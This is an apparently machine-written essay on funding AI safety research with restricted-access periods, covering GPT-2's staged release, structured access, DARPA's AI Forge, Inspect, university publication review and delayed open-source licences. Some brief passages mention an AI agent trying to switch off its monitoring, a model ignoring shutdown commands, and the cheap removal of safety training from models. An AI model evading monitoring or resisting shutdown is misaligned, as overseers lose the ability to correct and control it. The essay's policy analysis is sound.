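# Funding AI safety research with a period of restricted access before public release

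## What a restricted period is and who pays for it

AI safety researchers try to find out whether AI systems could cause serious harm, and to make that harm less likely. Their work produces papers, software, sets of test questions and sometimes access to a model that outsiders could not otherwise examine. Much of this goes public as soon as it is ready, but sometimes the people who paid for it or made it agree that only certain people or organizations may use it at first. The restricted period is the time during which that limit holds, and the release trigger is the date, event or decision that ends it.

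The most familiar motive for restricting access is fear of misuse. Many results are dual-use, meaning they are useful both for protection and for causing harm. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network also gives an intruder a list of things to try. Another motive is to prevent what researchers call contamination. If test questions circulate online, they may end up in the training data for a developer's next model, which then scores well because it was trained on the answers. Sometimes the funder just wants to use the research before its competitors do.

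There is no standard way to write the terms of a restricted period, so each arrangement has to be examined individually. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found no standards body for the release of AI systems and no usual length for a staged release. She noted that serious study of a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) has since drafted a code with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on hazardous information, but it remains a proposal.

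### Five questions for any arrangement

1. What do the parties withhold: a paper, code, test questions, the answers, or access to a model?
2. Who may use it in the meantime?
3. Who owns it?
4. What is the release trigger?
5. Who may change the terms?

A restriction rarely covers everything. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists evaluation data and evaluation code as components separate from a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run it). An owner can open or close each component on its own. A team can therefore publish its full paper and keep back only a holdout set, which consists of test questions or answers that model developers never see, so that somebody independent can check a score. The owner can also widen access over time by opening the work to successively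 larger groups, which is called staged access.

The owner of the work chooses its licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work with few conditions. A delayed open-source licence limits some uses at first, then becomes open-source on a stated date.

Of the triggers that can end a restricted period, a date is the easiest to check. An event, such as a software maker releasing a fix, is nearly as easy if outsiders can see it happen. A decision is the hardest, because outsiders can't tell a slow decision from a refusal.

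The rules for changing an agreement's terms can undo all its other terms. Suppose an AI company pays a university team to build a test of whether coding assistants plant security holes in the software they write. The team publishes a paper on its method immediately but withholds the 500 questions and their answers, which only company staff, the team and one government institute may use until release. The company owns the test, and the contract sets release at twelve months after delivery. On those terms, the delay is short and fairly harmless. But another clause lets the company extend the period by six months at a time, on written notice, as often as it likes, so the company alone decides when to release the test. If each extension needed the university's consent, the company couldn't delay release beyond twelve months on its own.

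Some writers would take part of the choice away from the owner. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would pick who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not seem to risk their access by reporting something unflattering. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly asks policymakers for an independently mediated programme for researchers who need access to a company's model.

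### What each form of payment buys

With a grant, a funder supports work that researchers propose, and the researchers usually keep what they make. The funder influences the work mainly through the conditions it sets at the start (some grant programmes require an open licence) and the prospect of renewal. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through a call for safety research that closed in April 2025. It invited requests of every size, from quick funding for API credits (prepaid use of a company's model through a programming interface) to seed funding for whole organisations. A funder on that scale has influence even where the grant letter has no clause about publication. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

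A donor can also fund researchers through an intermediary. When OpenAI gave money to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on making AI systems do what people intend, a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helped to administer the grant. How much this reduces the donor's influence depends on who picks the projects and who reads the drafts.

Commissioned work gives the payer the most direct control. The client orders and pays for the work and usually owns the result, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, a mathematics test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers can publish only as far as the contract allows, so the negotiation before signing largely determines what they can release.

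Membership dues spread control among the funders. Companies or institutes pay regular fees to a consortium, which builds a test or tool that all of them need. The members typically steer the consortium through votes and working groups, so no single payer can easily bury a result. Together, though, they can still give themselves first use, and the restricted period then applies to everyone who did not pay.

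The sponsor of a prize, by contrast, pays only after somebody has produced what it asked for. It exercises control through rules it must write before anyone enters, such as whether entrants must open their code or whether the sponsor gets a licence to the winning method. If the rules leave publication to the winner, the sponsor has little leverage after it pays.

Funding can also come in kind, as computing time, model credits or early access instead of cash. For some safety work, this is the only kind that helps, because an ordinary grant can't buy the access the work needs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, observed that companies were restricting access to most of their recent leading models, which leaves outsiders without enough access for important safety research. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit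 Redwood Research, the same level of access as its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI has invited researchers to apply to examine models before launch, in *Early access for safety testing*.

The provider of such access can usually end it, which gives the provider leverage that a cash donor lacks after paying. The provider may also ask for publication review, a contractual right to read a paper before it appears and sometimes to delay it. OpenAI included that right in an early and unusually well-documented agreement of this kind, for its model GPT-2.

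### GPT-2 and release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Over the next nine months it released the remaining versions, from smallest to largest.

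| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Count in OpenAI's earlier posts |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The phrase "staged release" did not appear until May. That August, MIT Technology Review described the approach as a revision of OpenAI's initial position, and reported that some researchers considered withholding the model a smart precaution while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

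Meanwhile Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger models. An appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms, which answer most of the five questions. A partner got a free licence for approved research and could not pass the model on or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It also needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Limiting refusals to safety matters because it denies OpenAI the right to block a paper for being embarrassing, although OpenAI itself would interpret that limit.

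OpenAI alone decided when to release the full model. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In August it planned to release the model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version might change that plan. The Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI concluded that moving from the 774-million model to the largest added little risk, noted that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and released the full model.

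It is hard to say whether the nine months achieved anything. Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing misuse but few signs that they could carry it out, and conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to monitor. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model of their own. The absence of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The case now matters mainly as a precedent, and Commey (2026) still treats it as the standard example of using time as a policy instrument in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

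### Why a copied file differs from a service

OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 as a downloadable file, so it could choose when a version came out but had no control over it afterward. As an alternative, Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposes that the developer keep the file and let people use the model through a controlled service. This is possible because a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use without having a copy. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

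The developer then needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what. With these, the developer can vet applicants, cap the number of queries and shut out anyone who breaks the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round those limits by altering the model or building another. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface. He did not count GPT-2. He calls holding back its larger sizes selective disclosure, a crude method because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at the risky things.

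Selective disclosure also can't be undone, and whoever receives the information can pass it on. In 2022, for example, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts. She thinks restricting downloads still has some value as a barrier but is unreliable as a technical control, because researchers share things within their own circles without the owner seeing it.

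A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, slow a user down, cut one off, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model entirely. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all of these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The safeguards built into that copy may not last either, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Commey accounts for this difference in a mathematical model of release decisions by applying a one-time penalty to open-weight policies because released weights can't be recalled.

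None of this makes a service fully secure. A determined user can train a copycat model on the service's answers, and Toh and Jain also cite a team that stripped protections from a closed model through the interface its owner provided for customising it. Structured access also concentrates power. Shevlane takes this criticism seriously and suggests that governments or independent bodies might set the terms of access.

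If the owner of a safety test emails 500 questions to ten laboratories, it has ten contracts but no way to get the questions back. A contractual promise to "withdraw" the dataset after delivery therefore depends on the recipients' honesty and the owner's willingness to sue. If the owner instead runs the test itself and returns only a score, it can stop offering the test at any time, but it still has to trust whoever operates the model under test, who can record the questions as they come in.

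### Four policies and what divides them

People who fund or produce safety research defend four release policies. The first is to publish the work openly as soon as it is complete, usually under a permissive licence. The second is a fixed delay, with a contract or licence naming the day the restriction ends. The third, a defenders-first policy, gives the work early to those who can use it to protect others, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing recently did. It follows the pattern of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can repair it before telling the public. The fourth sets no release date, so the holder decides when to lift the restriction and may never do so.

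People who hold these positions disagree about whether a test must stay secret to stay valid, whether funders can control access to research without also shaping its findings, and how much harm a delay does when AI systems change every few months.

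## The case for publishing from the start

Most academic scientists publish their work when they finish it, and supporters of publishing from the start want safety researchers to do the same. Researchers would post the paper, the code and the test data together, and anyone who wanted to hold something back would have to explain why.

The best argument for publishing from the start is that more people can check the work for mistakes. The makers of a safety test can easily get it wrong without noticing. Suppose a team reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. Readers who have the code may discover that the marking program counted garbled replies as refusals, or that the requests were too crude for any real attacker to send, but they can't check this from the paper alone. The few organisations with access during a restricted period could find the same errors,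 but the test's owner chose them, and some may be happy with the score as it is. Meanwhile, a company may be relying on that score to decide whether its next model is safe to sell.

It's also hard to predict who would make the best use of a tool, and owners tend to pick organisations they have heard of. A large AI company that is left out can build its own test, but a three-person nonprofit usually can't, and it may never learn that it could have applied for access.

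Outsiders with money will often rebuild what was withheld, as several groups did while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2. Some repetition is healthy, because a second team can confirm or overturn the first team's result. But a team that can't see the original can't compare the two versions closely, so it gets only part of this benefit from repeating all the work.

Immediate release also takes away the funder's power to decide who gets early access and when the work becomes public. Whoever makes those decisions can favour friends, stall or forget. The funder still has influence through choosing projects and renewing grants.

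### AI Forge

AI Forge is a recent attempt to build open licensing into a large funding programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian science in the United States, announced it in June 2026. The programme will pay American universities to work on interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (making a model withstand deliberate attack).

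DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to the programme's first 15 research challenges, explains that the government should pay for this research because companies underfund it. National security needs assurances that bring no immediate commercial payoff. This supports publishing from the start, since companies that would not have paid for the work have little claim to use it first.

DARPA raised the question of ownership before it had funded any projects. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information addressed to universities, the agency said it intended the intellectual property from funded projects to be shared among the programme's participants, preferably under an open-source licence such as MIT. Universities that could not accept a shared arrangement "should not respond". This is a good time to set such a condition, because universities have not yet hired staff or built projects around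 the money. DARPA later counted nearly 130 responses, which suggests that the condition did not deter many universities, although responding committed them to nothing.

The participants form what DARPA calls a forum, made up of universities, leading AI companies and government bodies. DARPA leads its Governing Council and NSF co-leads it, according to Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk by the DARPA official who manages the programme. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, does the administration. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that runs the programme's online platform, sets out the procedure:

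1. Riverside Research posts the call to forum members and passes the universities' submissions to the Council.
2. The Council picks the teams that will present their proposals at a Pitch Day, then picks the winners.
3. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
4. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the Council.

Riverside Research is formally an intermediary between the government and the universities, but it doesn't choose the projects, so it does little to reduce the sponsors' influence.

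The terms changed somewhat between the June request and the first round of applications.

| Term | DARPA's request, June 2026 | First cycle, as GovSignals describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | $750,000 to $3 million or higher | At most $1.5 million, including labour and overhead |
| Duration | Up to one year | 12 months |
| Licence | Preferably open-source, such as MIT | Permissive; Apache 2.0 encouraged, equivalents with government approval |

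Support for each team has probably been cut by less than the cap. GovSignals tells applicants to leave computing hardware and cloud costs out of their main cost estimate, and Marge lists computing and credits for leading companies' models among the things the forum provides. A team could therefore receive substantial support in kind on top of the cash. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces a US government release that puts the whole AI Forge programme at $40 million. That would pay for 26 projects at $1.5 million each if administration cost nothing.

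The preference for Apache 2.0 over MIT matters in practice because Apache 2.0 expressly licenses the contributors' relevant patents, while MIT does not mention patents. Without such a licence, a university might give its code away and still argue that users owed it money for the patented method inside. GovSignals also says that applicants must disclose any existing intellectual property they bring to a project, whether or not it is permissively licensed. Otherwise, a team could publish an open program that outsiders could not use because it runs only with a closed component.

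### Whether forum members see the results first

An open licence sets out what people may do with a copy once they have one, but it doesn't require anyone to make the work publicly available. An AI Forge team could give its code to the companies in the forum under Apache 2.0 in month ten, post it publicly in month sixteen, and comply with the licence throughout.

There are signs that members will see results early. DARPA's June request described sharing among forum participants, not with the public. The teams demonstrate their results to the Governing Council. Marge includes a diagram of the forum that lists "early software releases" and intellectual property among the benefits, apparently for the AI companies, though the diagram is not entirely clear. DARPA also presents the programme to companies as a chance to draw on university talent for "pre-competitive" problems, meaning those that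 rivals can work on together.

However, the licence would make a long head start difficult to enforce. Anyone who receives code under Apache 2.0 may redistribute it, so a single forum member could end the restricted period by uploading the files. The programme would need a separate confidentiality clause to prevent that. GovSignals' public questions and answers mention no such clause, but they are only a digest, and for at least some conditions they refer applicants to a fuller Opportunity Notice that is not on the public site. People outside the forum can therefore learn which licence DARPA wants, but not whether a release trigger exists. A programme that favours open results could easily fix this by publishing its model subcontract.

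AI Forge is much stricter about who may do the work. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before they take part in the pitch phase. National laboratories can't join, and each university may submit only one proposal per cycle. The projects must also count as fundamental research, a US legal category that suits openness because it covers work whose results researchers ordinarily publish.

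AI Forge has shown that a defence agency is willing to ask for permissive licences, but it is too early to say whether the programme will produce open tools. GovSignals at one point counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle has since closed. A newer GovSignals page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine challenges for a second cycle, a fourth research area called AI assurance, and a schedule due on 23 October 2026, but no awards.

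### When AI companies supply the money

Governments pay for AI Forge's grants, but some other funds take money from the companies whose models the researchers study. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads, has over £27 million, including a donation from OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. The Forum set up the AI Safety Fund with contributions from those companies and from philanthropists.

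A company donor might welcome a new method for making models safer but dislike a paper showing that the method fails on the company's own product. The grant agreement determines whether the donor can do anything about it. If the university owns the work and the agreement gives nobody a right to review papers before publication, the donor can complain but can't stop the paper. If the donor or the fund may ask for a delay, much depends on how long the delay can last and which reasons are permitted. An agreement that promises only that "results will be open" settles none of this, because it doesn't specify when.

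The same goes for a government institute's other grants and for a philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving, though a government may worry about security and a philanthropic funder about its reputation or about helping the wrong people. AI Forge's public terms would not settle the matter either. They cover the licence in some detail but not when work can be published or who decides on exceptions. An applicant to any of these funders should ask about both before signing, because a permissive licence is of little use to someone who is waiting for permission to publish.

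### Inspect

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also released Inspect, its own software for testing language models, in May 2024 under the MIT licence. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a log.

The public release of Inspect has brought the benefits that supporters of immediate release predict. A student can run a test with the same software that government testers use, paying only for the computing and the model. If two groups get different scores, they can compare their logs and settings instead of wondering whether their software differs. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built its own testing platform, Vivaria, but later moved its work to Inspect. One shared program is cheaper to maintain than several private ones, and bugs are more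 likely to be found when many people use it.

Inspect was an easy case, though, because it contains no dangerous instructions and publishing it doesn't reveal the questions in any particular test. The institute can release the software and still keep sensitive tasks private. Inspect is therefore good evidence for publishing testing software, but much weaker evidence for publishing everything that researchers put into it. The MIT licence also lets companies improve the software without sharing their improvements, which some advocates of openness regard as a loss and others as necessary for wide adoption.

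### Rules that open the paper

Public funders in the United States and the United Kingdom already require immediate access to much of the research they pay for. In an August 2022 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to stop letting journals impose a twelve-month embargo, with the new policies to take effect by the end of 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, requires immediate open access to peer-reviewed articles that acknowledge its funding and were submitted on or after 1 April 2022, normally under a licence that lets readers reuse the text with credit.

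These rules help readers who can't afford journal subscriptions more than they help someone who wants to rerun a safety test. UKRI asks authors to state how others can access the underlying data, but an author can comply by explaining that the data are not available. The American memorandum goes further, calling for agencies to make the data behind a paper open by default, with exceptions for matters such as privacy and security. But its definition of data centres on the recorded facts needed to validate a finding, and software fits that definition awkwardly. A team might publish its paper and a spreadsheet of scores but keep the program that produced the scores.

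"Immediate" access is also counted from the day of publication. Neither rule makes researchers submit a paper as soon as they finish it, or submit one at all. If a contract lets the funder hold a manuscript for six months before it goes to a journal, the public still gets free access on the day the article appears, but the article appears six months later. A funder that wants safety tools in use quickly has to name the code and test data in the grant agreement and set a release deadline that runs from the day the work is completed.

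### Material that is dangerous to publish

Some safety research could help the people it is supposed to stop. In one of AI Forge's first challenges, for example, DARPA asks for defences against attackers who repeatedly probe an AI system and learn from its responses. It also wants researchers to model these attackers well enough to simulate long campaigns, and a realistic attack simulator is close to an attack tool. GovSignals' public answers mention information-protection requirements but no exception to the licence for a project that turns out to be hazardous.

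Supporters of immediate release can reply that the dangerous part is often small. The team in this example could publish its defence, its measurements, the simulator's general design and a version of the simulator that uses only well-known attacks. It would withhold the attacks that still work against systems in use. Other researchers could then study most of the project and test the defence against their own attacks. To keep the exception from growing, the team should write down what harm it expects from the withheld part and why the rest can't be misused without it, and somebody should review the decision on a set date. Navaie's draft code would make this sort of judgement routine.

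Publishing the paper while withholding hazardous material, such as code, works when researchers can separate the hazard from the finding. Sometimes they can't. If the discovery is a simple trick that removes the safeguards from every major model, a competent programmer can rebuild it from a two-page description, so withholding the code achieves very little. The team must then withhold the paper too, which leaves nothing to publish. It is hard to know how often this happens, partly because unpublished work leaves little to count.

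Publishing something harmful is also a harder mistake to correct than withholding something harmless, because a team can't take back what it has published. Delay can do permanent harm too, for example if a company sells a model with a flaw that outsiders would have caught. Still, the difference justifies more caution with working attacks than with a program such as Inspect, and it seems wrong to demand equally strong evidence of danger before withholding either one.

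Someone has to decide which results qualify for an exception to immediate release. If the funder decides, it becomes the gatekeeper that immediate release was supposed to remove, and it may treat embarrassing results as hazardous. The GPT-2 agreement left OpenAI in that position. An outside reviewer who understands the hazard and has no stake in the result would be a better choice. Such reviewers are scarce, and there may not be time to find one in an urgent case, so a small grant programme might reasonably settle for a named official who has to give written reasons.

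## The case for a fixed delay in contracts and licences

With a fixed delay, the parties agree on a release date before the work starts, so nobody has to decide at the end of the restricted period whether the results are safe, embarrassing or useful to a competitor. The public has to wait, but it can check whether the results were released on time. The funder gets a head start, which may be its only reason to pay for the research.

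Suppose a company is considering paying $1 million for a tool that detects when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) tries to switch off its monitoring. Having the tool is worth $400,000 to the company, and each month that competitors lack it is worth another $100,000. If the tool had to be public from the first day, the company would lose $600,000, so it would decline. With a six-month head start, it would break even, and everyone else would get the tool six months late rather than not at all.

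The same calculation shows how long the delay should be. If six months is enough to persuade the company to pay for a tool, a twelve-month delay makes the public wait an extra six months for no benefit. However, only the company knows the figures, and it will be tempted to exaggerate them. The argument is also much weaker for a government or a charity, which usually has no competitors to stay ahead of.

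A fixed release date lets outsiders plan ahead. A small testing group can set aside staff to repeat the work, and a university can put the tool on next year's course. But outsiders usually can't enforce the date, because they didn't sign the contract. If the company goes bankrupt before then, or its lawyers forget, the files may not be uploaded on time. The parties can guard against this by giving a copy to a third party, such as a library, to publish on that date.

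### Publication review at universities

Academic researchers mostly meet fixed delays in the form of publication review. A typical review runs as follows:

1. The researchers send the sponsor their manuscript before they submit it to a journal or conference.
2. The sponsor has a set number of days to look for confidential information that it lent to the project, and for inventions that somebody could patent.
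3. The researchers or their university remove the sponsor's confidential information.
4. If the paper describes a patentable invention, the university may hold it a little longer while somebody files the application, because publishing first can destroy the right to a patent.
5. The researchers submit the paper.

Arizona State University's *RSP 406* (2004, revised March 2025) allows 30 days for the sponsor's review, and up to 90 days in total if there may be a patent to file. Say a team there sends its sponsor a paper on 1 March 2027. The sponsor has until 31 March to respond. On 20 March it points out that one paragraph gives the size of an unreleased model, which it had told the team in confidence, and the university deletes the figure. The sponsor also thinks the team has invented something patentable. The 90 days include the 30 for review, so the application has to be ready by 30 May.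 If it is filed on 2 May, the delay is no longer needed and the team can submit its paper the next day.

Harvard University's *Policy on Publications* (2011) allows a delay of 30 days and, when necessary, another 30. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) allows up to 90 days for patenting or for the sponsor's comments. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* allows 60 days for review and 90 for intellectual property, but no more than 90 in total. For a paper that reaches the sponsor on 1 March, these limits give the following dates.

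| University | Sponsor's review ends by | Latest end of the delay without special approval |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State | 31 March | 30 May |
| Harvard | 31 March | 30 April |
| Oregon | 30 April | 30 May |
| Stanford | 30 May | 30 May |

If a sponsor at Harvard misses its deadline, the researchers go ahead with publication. The sponsor may comment on the paper but can require only the removal of confidential information it supplied. Oregon refuses any term that gives a sponsor a veto. Under OpenAI's GPT-2 agreement, by contrast, partners needed written approval to publish, so a missing reply could delay a paper indefinitely.

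A sponsor's control over publication depends heavily on what counts as its information. If a company lends a team its unpublished training method, the method belongs to the company, but the team's discovery that the resulting model ignores 4% of shutdown commands is a research result. A contract that defines "confidential information" broadly enough to include that result would give the company something close to a veto over publication. Stanford limits this risk by requiring whoever supplied the information to identify the sentences that reveal it and to promise not to obstruct the paper for any other reason.

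A 90-day delay isn't much of a head start, and a funder that wants a year needs an exception. At Arizona State, the contract officer and the researcher would have to work out a publication waiver. At Harvard, the provost's office has to approve a longer limit, and the sponsored research office records these exceptions and reports on them every year. Stanford's dean of research can also approve a longer delay, but the request must explain who will control publication and how the researcher can publish within a defined period "regardless of other considerations". Stanford also forbids faculty to put students on such a project if the delay could hold up a thesis.

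### The fundamental research rule

American universities have another reason to keep delays short. US export law restricts the transfer of some technology and software to foreigners, including foreign colleagues in the same laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a section of the export regulations, exempts the products of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. The research qualifies only if scientists ordinarily publish that sort of result and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

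A private sponsor can review a paper without the university losing this exemption, but only for narrow purposes. The sponsor may check that publication would not compromise patent rights, provided that the delay is temporary. It may also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. The regulation requires that the review be "solely" for these purposes, so the sponsor can't also consider whether the paper would help a competitor or is too dangerous to publish.

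The exemption depends on the researchers being free to publish. If they sign a contract that lets the sponsor forbid publication, the work becomes subject to the export regulations, even if the sponsor never uses that power. Whether a foreign student then needs a licence depends on the technology and the countries involved, so someone has to check. UMass Chan Medical School warns its researchers that they may face limits on the participation of foreign persons, and Arizona State mentions "substantial penalties" for the university. In a laboratory with many foreign students, limits on participation could do more damage than the delay.

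The regulation doesn't specify how long a "temporary" delay may last, so universities have chosen their own limits. UMass Chan asks about any review longer than 90 days, while Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* sets the limit at 120. A 100-day delay for a patent could therefore prompt an export control inquiry at UMass Chan but not at Iowa State. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* notes that the rules on arms exports, which are worded more strictly, do not explicitly allow a sponsor to review a paper for patents or proprietary information.

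A funder might reasonably ask for the right to hold back a dangerous finding, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but a private sponsor's safety review is not among the reviews the regulation permits. Researchers may choose to withhold part of their work, but that part then falls under the export regulations. A team that published its paper but withheld 500 test questions would probably keep the exemption for the paper and lose it for the questions. The regulation is more lenient about controls that the US government imposes on research it funds, which matters for AI Forge, whose projects must count as fundamental research.

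A fixed delay has one clear advantage over an indefinite one. Work that lost the exemption because of a publication restriction can qualify again once every such restriction has expired. If a contract bars publication until 1 March 2028, the university knows when that restriction will expire, whereas one that lasts until the sponsor is satisfied may never end.

### Licences that become open-source on a date

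Software companies have long delayed open release. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) traces the practice back to the GNU project, Richard Stallman's effort to build a free operating system. Stallman accepted an older version of Ghostscript, a program that prepares pages for printing, because users had full freedom to change and share that version. The Open Source Initiative's *A historic view of the practice to delay releasing Open Source software* limits the definition of delayed release to companies that open their code "in a planned fashion", which excludes those that merely give away a product they have stopped selling.

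The founders of MariaDB, a database company, created the Business Source License. SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of software licences, gives the full text. Anyone may copy, change and redistribute the software at once, but may not use it in production, meaning for real use rather than testing. The owner can relax this restriction by adding an Additional Use Grant. The owner must also name a change date. An open-source licence takes over on that date or on the fourth anniversary of the software's first public distribution, whichever comes first.

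Four years is the maximum, and owners can choose less. AboutCode, which keeps another licence database, has an example from the software maker Directus with a change date three years after release. Sentry, a company that sells software for tracking errors, also used three years before deciding that even this was probably too long. In Sentry's *Introducing the Functional Source License*, the company complained that a four-year wait can make the eventual opening feel like "only a token effort". It also disliked the Additional Use Grant, because every owner writes its own and a customer's lawyers have to read each one. (Sentry was sponsoring the Open Source Initiative's research into delayed publication at the time, so it was hardly a neutral party.)

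Sentry's replacement, the Functional Source License, bars only competing use, which means offering the software to others in a commercial product or service that could replace the owner's. SPDX's *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, MIT Future License* limits this restriction to two years and expressly permits non-commercial research from the start. The licence's website, Fair Source's *FSL*, offers Apache 2.0 as the alternative to MIT.

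| Term | Business Source License 1.1 | Functional Source License 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Barred at first | Production use, unless the owner grants an exception | Competing commercial use |
| Longest delay | Four years | Two years |
| Licence that follows | GPL 2.0 or later, or one compatible with it | MIT or Apache 2.0 |
| Clock | Separate for each version | Separate for each version |

Unlike a permissive licence, the GPL requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to share the source code on the same terms.

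These licences were developed for business software, but a safety tool could use either one. Suppose the company with the monitoring tool makes version 1.0 public on 1 March 2027 and version 2.0 a year later. Under the Business Source License, with no exceptions and the longest delay, a hospital could test version 1.0 immediately, but to monitor the agents that handle its patients' records it would have to buy a commercial licence or wait until 1 March 2031. For version 2.0, the wait would last until 1 March 2032. Under the Functional Source License, the hospital could use both versions as soon as they came out. Only a company that wanted to sell a rival product based on the code would have to wait, until 1 March 2029 for version 1.0 and 1 March 2030 for version 2.0.

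Because each version has its own delay, the free version is always an old one, and the owner still has a newer one to sell. Under the Functional Source License, even a small change uploaded to a public code repository gets its own two years. If the owner fixed a serious bug in February 2029, a competitor could use version 1.0 freely a month later but would have to wait until 2031 for the fix, or write its own. MariaDB's *Adopting and Developing BSL Software* describes a less strict practice, in which the company sets a new change date only for versions that add features. MariaDB recommends four years for most software but suggests that an earlier date may suit a program that changes rapidly, as most tools for testing AI do.

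Once the owner has published the code under one of these licences, nobody has to do anything more to release it. People already have the files, and the new permission takes effect on the set date. Under the Functional Source License, the grant is irrevocable, so a buyer of the company couldn't cancel the release. MariaDB says that later changes to its licence's use limits don't apply to earlier versions. These licences are much more dependable than a contract in which a company promises to publish something that only it has.

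But this kind of licence can't keep anything secret. An attacker can read the code on the first day and will ignore the terms of use. MariaDB replaced the word "Software" with "Licensed Work" so that people could apply its licence to other things, and the owner of a set of test questions could presumably use it too. The questions would still be open to contamination, which is why test makers who delay the release of their prompts keep them private in the meantime. Delayed open-source licences therefore work well for protecting an investment in a program such as a monitor, but they can't hold back working attacks.

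### Google DeepMind's reported hold on papers

A company can also delay publishing research that it funds with its own money. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing (summarised in Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

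The embargo seems to have been only part of the policy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays the scientists' claim that DeepMind held some papers for up to six months and refused to release others at all. The refused papers reportedly included some that revealed sensitive details of Google's Gemini models, and some about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, which DeepMind feared would look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. These refusals are more worrying for safety than the delays, because a paper about a vulnerability is safety research, and avoiding a quarrel with a competitor is a poor reason to suppress it.

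DeepMind defended the changes, saying that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, and that it still shared a great deal of work with academics. It acknowledged that its policy had changed, which ITdaily dates to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google laboratory. But the head of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules.

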